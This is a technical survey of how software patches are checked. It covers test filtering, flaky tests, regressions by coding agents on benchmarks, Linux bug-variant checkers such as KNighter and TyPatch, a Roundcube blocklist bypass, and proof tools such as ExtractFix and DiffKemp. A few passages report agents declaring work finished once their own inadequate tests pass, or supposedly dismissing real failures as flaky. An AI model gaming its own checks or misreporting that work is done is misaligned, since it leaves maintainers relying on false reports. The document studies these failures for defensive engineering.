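One is a set of rules under which a failure is probably a false alarm if the test requires a function to be called a certain number of times, or if the test's imitation of another component is broken. A failure is more suspicious if a value changes from true to false although nobody edited the expression that computes it. Any change in behaviour is suspicious when the author meant only to reorganise the code.

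The other filter consists of three language models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They read the test, the failure, the change and its inferred intention, then rate how likely the change is to have introduced a bug. Discarding the lowest-scoring catches reduced the reviewers' work by about 70%. More than 98% of the discarded catches were false alarms, but Becker and colleagues point out that nearly all weak catches are false alarms, so rejecting everything would also score well. They believe the filter discarded no real bugs, but they did not measure this.

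Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed that the change in behaviour was a mistake, and four of those mistakes would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 messages, about 80%, were false alarms. Each took an engineer at most a few minutes to dismiss, because the team described the behaviour instead of showing the test. For example, they might tell the engineer that an expression used to be true and is now false, and ask whether that was expected.

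This works because the author usually knows the answer. If an agent wrote the change, the person responsible for it may never have thought about that expression. Asking a model is not yet a good substitute. In an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), models that reviewed finished code were right about whether it was correct 53% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

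### False failures

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Common causes include random numbers, assumptions about timing, and reliance on a live service. Even a low rate adds up. If each test fails falsely once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one false failure among 1,000 tests is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The chance is 99.995% for the 10,000 tests that a change to Facebook's mobile code could affect. When Facebook collected data for its predictor, it reran each failed test up to ten times. Tests that failed and then passed outnumbered those that failed every time by about four to one.

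Other companies also commonly rerun a failed test and accept the result if one repetition passes, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026). A single rerun would lower the chance of a false alarm among the 1,000 tests from 63% to 0.1%, because the same test would have to fail twice in a row.

But this remedy also hides real bugs. Suppose a patch introduces a race condition that makes a test fail in one run out of five. If one pass in ten runs is enough, the test will block the patch about once in ten million attempts. Le and colleagues apply the opposite rule to PoCs, rejecting a patch if any of ten runs crashes. That rule would usually catch the same bug. A fairer check is to run the unreliable test many times on both the old and new code and compare how often it fails.

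Finding the cause of a flaky failure takes more work. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests of whole applications and identified a cause from the test code and log for only 42% of them.

False failures are especially misleading for an agent that edits code until the tests pass. If the agent changes something in response to a test that fails falsely once in 1,000 runs, the test will almost certainly pass on the next run, so even a useless edit will seem to have worked. If the agent instead learns to dismiss failures as flaky, it will ignore some real ones.

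Even accurate failure reports can lead agents to break working code. After each failed task, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair. The agents completed more of their work, but the share of trials in which they broke a previously passing test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. A false report would carry a similar risk with no benefit. When told which test had failed, agents repaired between a quarter and a half of their mistakes, compared with between a tenth and a third when they weren't told. A test system that works with agents should therefore rerun a failing test before reporting it, and name the test in the report.

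Agents also add to the problem of flakiness when they write tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that a static check flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones, mainly because agents used random values and files carelessly.

### Giving an agent the map

Companies usually select tests after a programmer submits a change. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, give the selection to the agent while it is still working. Their tool reads a Python project and links tests to code through file names, function calls and imports. It then scores each test for a given change:

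score = 0.7 × (weight for the type of link) + 0.3 × (confidence in the link)

A test that directly exercises the changed code scores 0.965 (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1), while one linked only by an import scores 0.485 (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.45). The tool writes the links to a text file, and the agent gets 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures. Like other static methods, the tool can't follow connections that a program makes only at run time.

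Alonso and colleagues tried it on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model they ran on consumer hardware. They also tested general instructions for *test-driven development*, in which a programmer writes tests before the code.

| | No help | General instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
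| Old tests broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke an old test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

Most of the paper's headline result, a 70% drop in the rate of broken tests, comes from two Astropy tasks. The number of patches that broke something hardly changed. Without help, the agent broke all 322 old tests in one task and all 80 in the other. With the map, it broke 12 in the first and produced no patch for the second. Excluding both tasks, the rate is 1.8% without help and 1.7% with the map. The apparent harm from the general instructions also comes mostly from a few tasks, with four accounting for 683 of the 799 broken tests.

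The map may well prevent very large regressions, because an agent that runs even one relevant test will notice that it has broken all 322. But the evidence for this comes from only two tasks, and there is almost no evidence that the map prevents smaller regressions. In a second trial, with 25 tasks and another small model, no patch broke an old test with or without the tool.

Stronger models also break old tests. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark based on a framework for numerical computing, 27.1% of Claude 4.6's patches broke at least one old test, compared with 16.1% of Claude 4.7's. For OpenAI's Codex, the share rose from 28.1% with version 5.3 to 36.7% with 5.4, then fell to 23.6% with 5.5. Each Codex version solved more tasks than the last, so a higher solve rate does not guarantee fewer side effects.

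### Regressions over a long series of changes

A small chance of breaking something may be acceptable in a single patch, but those chances accumulate over months of development. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project and aims for one that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later.

Two agents work for up to 20 rounds. In each round, an "architect" reads the list of tests that should pass but don't, and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" then edits the code to meet them. Chen and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which no passing test ever broke. It was below 25% for most of the 20 models they tried, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%.

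These figures probably overstate the problem for agents in normal use, because the programmer isn't allowed to run any tests and learns of a regression only if the architect mentions it in a later round. Chen and colleagues also report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds, but this was true of only 12 of the 20 models. If each model were equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, at least 12 would show an increase about a quarter of the time.

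Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, published in November 2026, lets agents run tests and uses newer models. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result. Each model attempted every chain eight times. The table gives percentages of attempts for five of the ten models.

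| Model | All tests pass at the end | A passing test broke along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 35.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 40.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 42.8 |

If every request carried the same risk, these regression rates would work out to 1.3% to 2.8% per request, which a reviewer might tolerate in one patch. But requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code, and the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed.

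The agents usually broke something they had built for an earlier request in the same chain. A dependency map would not have selected the hidden test for that feature, because the test was not in the repository. Meta's test selection depends on developers adding tests as they add features, and an agent working alone has to do the same. Its own tests may not be enough. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake.

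### Changes in speed

A patch can make a program half as fast and still pass the regression suite, unless a test happens to time out.

To check how a patch affects speed, someone has to measure the old and new versions under the same conditions. The Linux project has a robot that does this. In *stress-ng.sockfd.ops_per_sec 6.1% improvement*, a thread on the kernel's mailing list, the robot compared a commit with its parent on a 60-second test of network sockets and found a gain of 6.1%, which grew to 12.8% with a further patch. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found little evidence on whether agents' performance patches produce measurable gains, and found that projects reject these patches more often than agents' other patches.

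A patch in Linux 6.15 shows how easily a change that could affect speed can pass review. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports on a talk in which the kernel developer Sasha Levin presented the patch as a good example of AI-written code. An unnamed language model wrote the whole patch and its description, and Levin reviewed and tested it.

Levin's patch, *Use hashtable.h for event_hash* (2025), replaces a hand-written lookup table with the kernel's standard one. The old table had the annotation __read_mostly, which groups a variable in memory with others that the kernel often reads but rarely changes. This can matter because processors move memory in blocks. When one core writes to a variable, other cores may have to reload the whole block, including neighbours that haven't changed. The new table lacks the annotation, although the standard library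 offers a version that would have kept it. The patch's description doesn't mention the removal.

A reader noticed the omission in the comments under Corbet's article. Levin, who had also written the standard library, admitted missing it. The maintainer who accepted the patch, commenting as nevets, had missed it too. In *ReviewGPT* (nevets, 2025), the maintainer explains that the table is used only for trace output, where speed is not critical, so the annotation could probably go, but that it should have been removed in a separate patch.

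The patch therefore had an unintended effect, but nobody in the discussion reported a slowdown. Removing the annotation can even improve performance. In January 2026, Li RongQing proposed removing it from a variable in the kernel's networking code because frequent updates to that variable could slow access to neighbouring variables.

Levin made the same mistake without AI 13 years earlier. The patch *tracing output: use new hashtable implementation* (2012) proposed the same conversion and also dropped the annotation. Its new declaration of the table is identical to the model's, and the patch is public, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, including the mistake.

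No functional test could have caught the dropped annotation, and a benchmark probably wouldn't have either, because the table has little effect on speed. A reader caught it by comparing the deleted line with its replacement. The maintainer had assumed that Levin wrote the patch and would not have dropped the annotation without saying so. The maintainer would have looked more closely if the description had disclosed that a model wrote the patch.

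## The Linux kernel: finding the other instances of a fixed bug

In 2016 Linux developers fixed a flaw in how several filesystems handle permissions, but they missed tmpfs, a filesystem that keeps its files in memory. The tmpfs flaw received its own CVE in 2017. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 26 security fixes in the Linux kernel that later needed correcting. In 11 of them, the first patch left some of the original defects in place. Most of the faulty fixes were discovered within 50 to 200 days, but one went unnoticed for 1,564 days. The team finished this work in 2022, so the mistakes it describes are those of human programmers.

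The tests for the repaired filesystems would have passed whether or not tmpfs was still broken. A dependency graph like Meta's doesn't help either, because the code with the remaining flaw may not depend on the code that changed. Someone has to search the rest of the code for the same mistake, which security researchers call *variant analysis*.

Finding the other instances of a fixed bug is more important in Linux than in most projects. The kernel has over 30 million lines of code, and each maintainer looks after a small part of it, so a person who fixes one driver may never see the same mistake in another. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao et al., 2025) reports 16 separate fixes for unchecked calls to a single macro that can fail. It also points out that each published fix shows attackers a pattern to search for.

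### A pattern for a missing check

Device drivers often reserve memory with the function devm_kzalloc. If no memory is left, it returns NULL, an address that points to nothing. A driver that uses this address will crash, so drivers should check for NULL first.

Coccinelle, a tool that kernel developers have long used, searches for mistakes like this with patterns that look like C code. A simple pattern for the missing check is:

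```
@@
expression x;
identifier f;
@@
  x = devm_kzalloc(...);
  ... when != x
* x->f
```

The lines between the @@ signs declare x as a placeholder for any expression and f as a placeholder for any field name. The first line of the pattern matches a call to devm_kzalloc, whatever its arguments. The next matches any code that follows, as long as x doesn't appear in it. The last matches an access to a field of x, and the asterisk makes Coccinelle report it. If the driver checks x in between, x appears in that code and the pattern doesn't match.

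Coccinelle can also rewrite code. A line that starts with a plus sign adds code at every match, so a similar pattern could insert the missing checks. But the right response to a failure varies. One function may return an error code, while another must first release something it has reserved.

The pattern also misses some real instances. In a driver for the SPI bus, which connects chips on a circuit board, the programmer stored the result of devm_kzalloc in an array, copied it to a variable with a shorter name, and used that variable without a check. The pattern doesn't match this code because the copy mentions x and the field access uses the new name. A search that can't follow *aliases*, which are different names for the same memory, will miss many bugs.

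### How KNighter turns a fix into a checker

An expert could write a better search for the SPI bug, but kernel developers fix thousands of bugs a year. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the searches instead. Each search is a *checker*, a small program that plugs into the Clang Static Analyzer, a general tool for C code. The analyser follows the possible paths through a function, using symbols in place of actual values, and calls the checker when certain events occur.

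The checker for the SPI fix keeps a table of memory regions. It marks a new region as unchecked after a call to devm_kzalloc, and as checked once the code compares the pointer with NULL. When the code copies the pointer, the checker records the copy as an alias. It warns if the code uses a region still marked unchecked, whether through the original pointer or an alias.

KNighter produces such a checker in six steps:

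1. **Describe the mistake.** The model reads the commit message, the edit and the whole function around it. KNighter favours narrow descriptions, such as "devm_kzalloc may return NULL", because a checker for every function that might return NULL would be much harder to write.
2. **Plan.** The model decides what the checker must keep track of and which events matter.
3. **Write the checker.** If the code doesn't compile, the model has up to five attempts to repair it.
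4. **Test it on the fix.** KNighter runs the checker on the affected files from before and after the fix. The checker is *valid* if the fix reduces the number of warnings and leaves fewer than 50. Otherwise KNighter starts again, up to ten times.
5. **Scan the kernel.** The scan stops after an hour or 100 warnings, and a model judges a random five of them. A checker passes if it gave fewer than 20 warnings in total, or if at most one of the five looks false.
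6. **Refine.** If the checker fails step 5, the model edits it to remove the false alarms, for up to three rounds. The new version must still distinguish the old code from the fixed code.

The first version of the SPI checker raised a false alarm because it did not recognise "if (unlikely(!p))" as a check. Kernel programmers often write checks this way, using *unlikely* to tell the compiler that the condition will rarely hold.

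Yang and colleagues ran KNighter with the model o3-mini on 61 past fixes covering ten kinds of bug, at about $0.24 per fix. KNighter produced valid checkers for 39 of the fixes, and 37 of those checkers passed the later steps. Of the 22 failures, 13 came from implementing a good plan badly, 7 from a bad plan, and 2 from misreading the original mistake.

Of the 37 checkers, 16 found nothing. A model filtered the reports from the other 21 and kept 90, of which 61 were real bugs, so the false-alarm rate after filtering was 32.2%. In a separate test of the filter, Yang and colleagues sampled 79 reports from valid checkers. Only 7 were real bugs. The filter kept all 7, along with 22 false alarms, but 7 is too few to show that it rarely discards real bugs.

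The results on the kernel itself are stronger evidence because its developers judged them. The team found 92 new bugs using these checkers and others built from 100 more fixes for null pointers. The bugs had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers had confirmed 77 and fixed 57 when the team reported its results, and 16 received CVE numbers. The checker for devm_kzalloc found three of the 92. Smatch, an analyser with checks written by kernel experts, detected none of the bugs. According to Yang and colleagues, it does not account for the fact that devm_kzalloc can return NULL.

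### Asking a model about every call

BugStone, built by Wu, Xiao and colleagues, looks for other instances of a bug without writing a checker. A model turns the fix into a one-sentence rule, for example that a certain function may return NULL and that the caller must check the result. A simple program then lists every call to the function, and the model reads each calling function and decides whether it breaks the rule.

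For the macro with 16 past fixes, the program listed 197 places and the model flagged 10. Four of the 10 broke the rule, and three of those four were bugs like the original.

The rule greatly improved accuracy when Wu, Xiao and colleagues tested Llama 4 on pairs of functions from before and after a fix. They counted a pair as correct if the model called the original function faulty and the fixed one sound. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right. The model got 17.3% without a rule and 79.1% with one.

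The team then applied 135 rules to the kernel. BugStone examined 148,664 pieces of code and flagged 22,568. Reviewers on the team checked a random sample of 400 flagged pieces and judged 246 (61.5%) to be true violations, compared with 92.2% of the model's warnings on the labelled pairs. One would expect a drop of about this size, because half of the functions in the pairs were faulty, whereas most calls in the kernel are fine. If one call in ten were faulty and the model made errors at the same rates as before, about 57% of its warnings would be right.

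Some of the 246 violations are harmless. In one, a function reserves memory and doesn't release it after an error, but its callers do. In others, the code runs so early in startup that maintainers consider a failure unlikely, and the module would exit if one occurred. Wu, Xiao and colleagues don't say how many of their findings led to fixes, so BugStone's 22,568 should not be compared with KNighter's 92.

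### Rules for a shared analyser

KNighter's main weakness is that the model has to write a new analysis program for every fix. Wang, Li and Li (2026) tried to remove this weakness in *TyPatch*, where the model writes only a short rule and one shared analyser applies all the rules.

Each rule describes the states an object can be in and the events that change its state. The result of devm_kzalloc starts as *maybe null* and becomes *non-null* on the branch where a check has succeeded. If the code uses it while it is still *maybe null*, it enters the *violation* state, and the analyser reports a bug. The shared analyser handles aliases, branches and calls between functions.

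One example shows why this helps. Wang, Li and Li used KNighter's method to generate 20 checkers for a missing check in a sensor driver, 10 with GPT-5.5 and 10 with Claude Opus 4.8. All 20 plans identified the mistake and all 20 checkers compiled, but only two checkers distinguished the old code from the fixed code. One of the failed checkers stored the pointer under one key and looked it up under another, so it lost track of the alias and gave no warning on either version. With TyPatch, both models wrote a working rule on the first attempt.

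TyPatch used 100 past fixes and three models to look for bugs in Linux 6.16. Its team read the code and judged that TyPatch had found 559 distinct bugs, of which kernel developers had confirmed 121 by September 2026.

| | KNighter | BugStone | TyPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Model | o3-mini | Llama 4 | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
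| What the model produces | a complete checker | a rule in words and a verdict on each call | a rule for a shared analyser |
| Findings | 92 bugs | 22,568 possible violations | 559 bugs |
| Confirmed by developers | 77 | not reported | 121 |
| Share of reports that were right | 67.8%, after a model filtered them | 61.5% of a sample | 7.6% to 8.7%, unfiltered |

The last row can't be used to rank the tools, because TyPatch's figure comes from unfiltered reports. In Yang and colleagues' test of their filter, about 9% of the reports were correct before filtering. On KNighter's own set of fixes, with GPT-5.5 and no filtering, 4.67% of TyPatch's reports were correct, compared with 0.31% of KNighter's.

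At TyPatch's rates, a reviewer would still have to read 11 to 13 reports for each real bug. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. A patch author who forwards unfiltered results leaves maintainers to find the other instances themselves.

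### What a clean scan can certify

Many static checks look for a path from a *source*, where an unsafe value enters, to a *sink*, where it does damage. With devm_kzalloc, the source is the call and the sink is the first use of the result. In other cases, the source might be a web request and the sink a command that deletes files. The analyser warns if it finds a path with no adequate check along it.

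To follow a value from one function to another, the analyser needs a *call graph*, a map of which functions call which. Indirect calls leave gaps in the map because the line of code that makes the call doesn't name a function. For example, each Linux filesystem supplies a table with the addresses of its functions for reading, writing and so on, and the kernel calls whatever address it finds there. An analyser can assume that the call might reach any function of the right type, which creates paths that never happen, or it can ignore the call and miss real paths.

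The number of paths is also a problem, since a function with 30 independent if statements in a row has over a billion. Hu and colleagues note that this can make it impractically slow to trace values through complex programs, so practical tools simplify the analysis. TyPatch ignores the jump back to the start of a loop and follows values only through calls whose target it can determine. BugStone analyzes one function at a time, so it reported a leak in a function whose callers release the memory.

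When the tools in this section give no warning, it means only that they found no match for one pattern on the paths they could follow. They can therefore miss errors. Some other analysers avoid this by always assuming the worst case, so a clean result from them can amount to a proof.

TyPatch's results suggest how much such scans miss. All three models started from the same 100 fixes and scanned the same kernel. The rules from Claude Opus 4.8 found the most bugs, 429 of the 559, so the best single scan missed at least 130 bugs that the others found. Each model found some bugs that the other two missed.

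Other instances are in code that the tool doesn't analyse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which developers fixed one version of a function for checking available memory but missed a second, which the kernel uses when it is built with a different security setting. An analyser that works on compiled code can check only one of the two versions in any given build. KNighter scanned a build with almost every option switched on, so it left out code that is compiled only when one of those options is off. In another case, the main kernel had the fix, but one release of Ubuntu, which keeps its own copy of the kernel, did not.

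#### When the first patch misunderstands the bug

This kind of search also depends on the patch fixing the actual cause of the bug. Liu, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the kernel crashed on a null pointer. The first fix dealt with the null pointer, but the actual fault was a missing lock, which let two threads interfere with each other. A search based on the first fix would look for unchecked pointers and overlook other places with the same missing lock, especially where it caused a different kind of crash.

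Testing the checker on the fix, as KNighter does in step 4, can't reveal that the patch changed the wrong thing, because the test shows only that the checker responds to whatever the patch changed. The agent's patch for mruby, which added a guard where the crash appeared, would have led to a search for missing guards in the virtual machine, although the mistake was in the compiler.

Bad rules can also produce many false positives. Wang, Li and Li compared all 249 of TyPatch's rules with the original fixes and found that 13 were based on a misunderstanding of the mistake. Those 13 produced 340 findings, only one of them a real bug. The fixes in this experiment were good, but an agent's patch may not be, so if one supplies the pattern, someone should confirm its diagnosis before acting on the search results.

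### Scanning again after the patch

If a checker warned about the old code, the next step is to run it on the patched code. The warning should disappear, and no new ones should appear. Rerunning a reusable checker takes only processor time, so a project can repeat the scan whenever the code changes. *Learning From Developers* (2026) presents a related system, FLINT, which examines new Linux patches as developers submit them. FLINT works from fragments of the source code, whereas KNighter and BugStone need all of it.

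A vanished warning is weaker evidence of a correct fix than it seems. KNighter's fixes were known to be good, so the absence of a warning on the fixed code was a sign that the checker worked. When an agent's patch is under test, the absence of a warning is instead taken as a sign that the patch works, which is valid only if the checker would still detect the defect in the new code.

Suppose a driver allocates memory, calls the result p, and sets p->count without checking that the allocation succeeded. The Coccinelle pattern reports this. An agent then moves the assignment into a helper function, which the driver calls as reset(p). The pattern no longer matches because the field access is now in a different function. The driver still crashes when memory runs out. An agent could make this change just to tidy the code, without meaning to hide the bug.

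Checkers often miss the bug they were written to find. In KNighter's experiments, 207 attempts produced a checker that ran but couldn't tell the old code from the fixed code. Of these, 173 reported no bug in either version. A team that ran one of these 173 checkers only on the patched code would get a clean result, but it wouldn't be evidence that the patch worked.

So the first precaution is to run the checker on the old code and make sure that it warns. The second is to remove the part of the patch that is supposed to fix the bug, such as a new check, and scan the patched code again. If the warning doesn't come back, the analyser has lost track of the value, and the clean result was meaningless. If the patch contains nothing whose removal should bring the bug back, as with the call to reset(p), a reviewer should ask how the patch fixes the bug.

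A warning that remains after a patch is also inconclusive. The first version of KNighter's devm_kzalloc checker would have kept warning about a correct patch if the new check used *unlikely*. An agent that kept editing until the warning disappeared would be changing correct code.

### Roundcube and the trouble with blocklists

A pattern search suits a mistake that occurs in many places in the code. It helps much less when many inputs trigger a defect in one place, as in the webmail program Roundcube. Markovic (2026) reports in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* that the Roundcube flaw took four CVEs to fix.

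The flaw was a *server-side request forgery*, which let an attacker make the mail server send requests on their behalf. The server can often reach machines on a private network that the attacker can't. In March 2026 the developers blocked links to private addresses, but the check missed other ways of writing the same addresses, as well as domain names that lead to them. They closed these gaps in fixes for three more CVEs, in May, July and August.

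The same network address can be written in many ways. The private address 10.0.0.1, for example, is shorthand for a 32-bit number, and a lot of software also accepts it as 167772161 or 0x0a000001. A filter that looks for text beginning with "10." will miss both. An attacker can also register an ordinary domain name and point it at 10.0.0.1.

After the March fix, an analyser looking for unchecked links would probably have found nothing, because the code now checked the link before making the request. Most such tools can detect a check but cannot determine whether it covers every spelling. Searching other places in Roundcube's code would not have helped either, because the problem was not there.

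A patch that uses a *blocklist* is complete only if the list rejects every input that triggers the defect. Whoever writes the list has to think of all those inputs, because an attacker can use any that it misses. It is usually safer to convert the input to a standard form before checking it. Here, the program could look up the numeric address that the server is about to contact, check it, and then connect to exactly that address. It must not look up the name again, because the answer might have changed.

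An exploiter agent like the one in P2Patch might expose such a gap by trying alternative spellings of the attack against the patched server, although it too would miss any spelling it didn't try.

### Are more fixes breaking?

The Roundcube case comes from a count by Terra Security, a security vendor. Its researcher Oren Yomtov searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed security advisory for cases where a later advisory described an earlier fix as incomplete or open to bypass. According to Markovic, the share of open-source fixes on GitHub that were later reported broken was low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026.

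The denominator is therefore the number of open-source fixes on GitHub, but Markovic gives neither that number nor the starting rate. An eightfold rise could take the share from 0.1% to 0.8% or from 2% to 16%, which would call for very different responses. A Russian report by Antipov (2026), *Linux чинят, а дыр становится больше*, says in a headline that the number of failed patches grew 11-fold. If both figures cover the same fixes over the same period, the total number of fixes grew by about 40%, and most of the increase in failed patches came from a higher failure rate.

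The count doesn't show that AI wrote the broken fixes, because it records only when someone reported a fix as broken. Kobie (2026), in *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'*, notes that Terra did not directly blame AI. The jump came in spring, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI announced models specialised in security. If people were using AI to study patches, they would have found more gaps even in patches no worse than before.

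Another of Terra's findings supports this explanation. Fixes for flaws that attackers had already exploited were later reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors. Yomtov thinks this is probably because more people study those patches. Flaws that developers usually fix with a blocklist were also far more common among the broken fixes than among CVEs in general, which is harder to explain by this extra scrutiny alone.

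The method misses some broken fixes as well. In February 2026 Microsoft patched a Windows Shell flaw that attackers were exploiting. The security company Akamai found a way around the patch, and Microsoft fixed that in April under a new CVE number. The April advisory doesn't mention the earlier flaw, so a search of advisories for failed fixes would not connect the two.

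## Proving a patch correct for all inputs: ExtractFix and DiffKemp

A proof can cover every input, including those that tests and static scans miss, but someone first has to state exactly what to prove. ExtractFix, a repair tool from 2020, proves that a particular crash can't happen again. DiffKemp, a tool for large C projects, checks whether two versions of a function do the same thing. Neither uses a language model, but the reasoning behind them applies to any patch, including one written by an agent.

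### From one crash to a general condition

ExtractFix needs a C program and one input that crashes it. It turns the crash into a *crash-free constraint*, a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches the failing line (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Beyond Tests*). A sanitizer reports which line failed and why, and a template supplies the condition, for example that a divisor must not be 0 or that a write to an array must fall inside the array.

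In the buffer example, the constraint only requires the number of the cell, 2k + 1, to be below 16. It isn't specific to the attack's k = 9 or the cell the attack overwrote.

A good patch often belongs earlier in the code than the crash, so ExtractFix must work out what has to be true at that earlier point. The *weakest precondition* is the least demanding condition there that still guarantees the condition needed later. To carry a condition back past an assignment, ExtractFix replaces the variable with the expression assigned to it. If the program sets *cell* to 2k + 1 just before the write, "cell is below 16" becomes "2k + 1 is below 16", which means k is at most 7 if k is a whole number. Requiring k to be at most 3 would also prevent the overflow but would rule out valid requests.

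When the code branches, each path has its own condition. Suppose a program sets y to x + 1 if i is positive and to x − 1 otherwise, and y must end up above 5. Then x must be above 4 when i is positive and above 6 when it isn't. ExtractFix collects these conditions by *symbolic execution*, running the code between the patch site and the crash with symbols in place of actual values.

ExtractFix considers patching a statement only if it ran during the crash, can affect the condition, and lies on every path to the failing line.

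### Asking a solver for an exception

An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* is a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The "theories" are sets of rules for things like integers and arrays. The solver either finds such values, shows that none exist, or stops without an answer. To prove that a guard works, one uses the solver to look for a request that gets past the guard and still breaks the condition. The proof succeeds if the solver shows that no such request exists.

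For the guard "k is not 9", the formula is

k ≠ 9 and 2k + 1 ≥ 16.

The solver can answer k = 8, which refutes the guard. For "k is below 8", the formula is

k < 8 and 2k + 1 ≥ 16.

No number satisfies both parts, so no request that passes this guard can write past the end. The solver proves this without trying each request.

ExtractFix uses the solver Z3 both to write patches and to check them. It generates a candidate expression, uses Z3 to search for an input for which the expression fails, adds that input to its requirements, and tries again until Z3 finds no such input.

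One of ExtractFix's repairs is in Coreutils, a collection of basic command-line programs. A function fills a block of memory with a pattern by copying what it has already written, doubling the filled part each time. A final copy fills the remainder. With a block of 13 bytes, the doubling stopped with 6 bytes filled, so the final copy had to move 7. Its source and destination therefore overlapped, which C's memcpy function does not allow. The constraint is that the block must be at most twice as long as the filled part when the final copy begins. ExtractFix changed the loop's test from i < size/2 to i <= size/2, the same change the developers made. Fix2Fit, an older tool that relies on tests, instead added "or i == 6", which fixes the overlap for a block of 13 bytes but not for one of 7.

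A loop test that is always true would also satisfy the formula. The loop would then keep copying past the end of the block, so the program would never reach the line that used to crash. ExtractFix avoids such patches by giving priority to expressions close to the original, but this priority is not part of the proof.

### How well ExtractFix works

Gao and colleagues tried ExtractFix on 56 known vulnerabilities in C programs. It found a correct constraint for 43 and produced a patch for each of those, in 9.5 minutes on average. Most failures came from pointers, because the debugging information did not show which variable held the bad address or the size of the block.

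The researchers compared ExtractFix's 43 patches with the developers' fixes by hand and judged 28 equivalent. Fix2Fit, the best of three older tools, produced 33 patches, 11 of them equivalent, but it could not run on every program.

Some of the other 15 patches were wrong because of loops. A loop can run for any number of iterations, and each number is a separate path, so ExtractFix analyzes only a fixed number of iterations. The condition it carries back may then be incomplete, and the guarantee does not cover inputs that make the loop run longer.

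Other patches stopped the crash but did not match what the developers wanted. In CVE-2017-7601, the image library Libtiff shifts 1 left by the number of bits per sample, which overflows at 63 or more. ExtractFix's patch rejects values of 63 and above, while the developers' patch rejects anything above 16. A tool that starts from the crash can't find the limit of 16 because the crash contains no information about it.

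The method also works best when the mistake is close to the crash. In these experiments, the average distance between the two was about 6, and the largest was 47. The method probably could not fix the mistake in mruby, which was in the compiler while the crash was in the virtual machine. *Presentation* (2022), which introduces a related tool called SymDefFix, adds that ExtractFix needs a crashing test to start and looks for patch sites only along the path to that crash.

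*Agent That Debugs* (2025) describes a more recent repair system that keeps ExtractFix's constraint but translates it into plain English. A language model then infers what should be true at earlier points in the program. This avoids the difficulties of symbolic execution, but the model's answer is a guess rather than a proof.

### The guard that refuses too much

The guard "k is below 7" passes ExtractFix's check because no request below 7 writes past the end of the buffer. But it also rejects 7, which is a valid request. To find this fault, the solver must check whether the guard rejects any k of at most 7.

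| Guard | Request that passes and overflows | Valid request that it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| k is not 9 | k = 8 | none |
| k is below 7 | none | k = 7 |
| k is below 8 | none | none |

The right-hand column compares the patched program with the old one on inputs outside C, where the condition is P′(x) = P(x). *Equivalence checkers* try to determine whether this condition holds for all inputs. Most translate both versions into formulas and pass these to a solver, which becomes impractical for large programs. DiffKemp gives up some precision to handle code the size of the Linux kernel.

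### How DiffKemp compares two versions

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, promises that certain kernel functions will stay stable throughout a major release. Red Hat Research's *DiffKemp* gives checking that promise as the tool's purpose. Malík and Vojnar (2021), in *Automatically Checking Semantic Equivalence between Versions of Large-Scale C Projects*, explain the procedure:

1. Compile both versions into LLVM's intermediate language, which has simpler instructions than C. A for loop and the equivalent while loop look the same in it.
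2. Simplify both versions, for example by removing code that can never run.
3. Match the parameters of the two functions by position, and global variables by name.
4. Go through both functions in step. Each pair of instructions must perform the same operation on matching values. At a branch, DiffKemp follows both sides, and at a call it compares the called functions too.
5. If two instructions differ, check whether the difference fits a pattern that counts as harmless. If it doesn't, report the functions as different.

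Steps 1 to 4 already deal with many harmless edits, such as new variable names. Malík and Vojnar found six more kinds by studying past changes to the kernel:

- A data structure gains a field, so the other fields move to new positions in memory.
- A programmer moves some code into a separate function. DiffKemp copies the function's body back into place and compares again.
- Named constants get new numbers but keep their names.
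- A warning message reports a different file or line number.
- A programmer reverses a condition and swaps its two branches.
- A block of code moves past other code that neither affects it nor depends on it.

Together, these methods cover 24 of the 29 kinds of edit in a published list of ways to reorganise C code.

### Speed and false alarms

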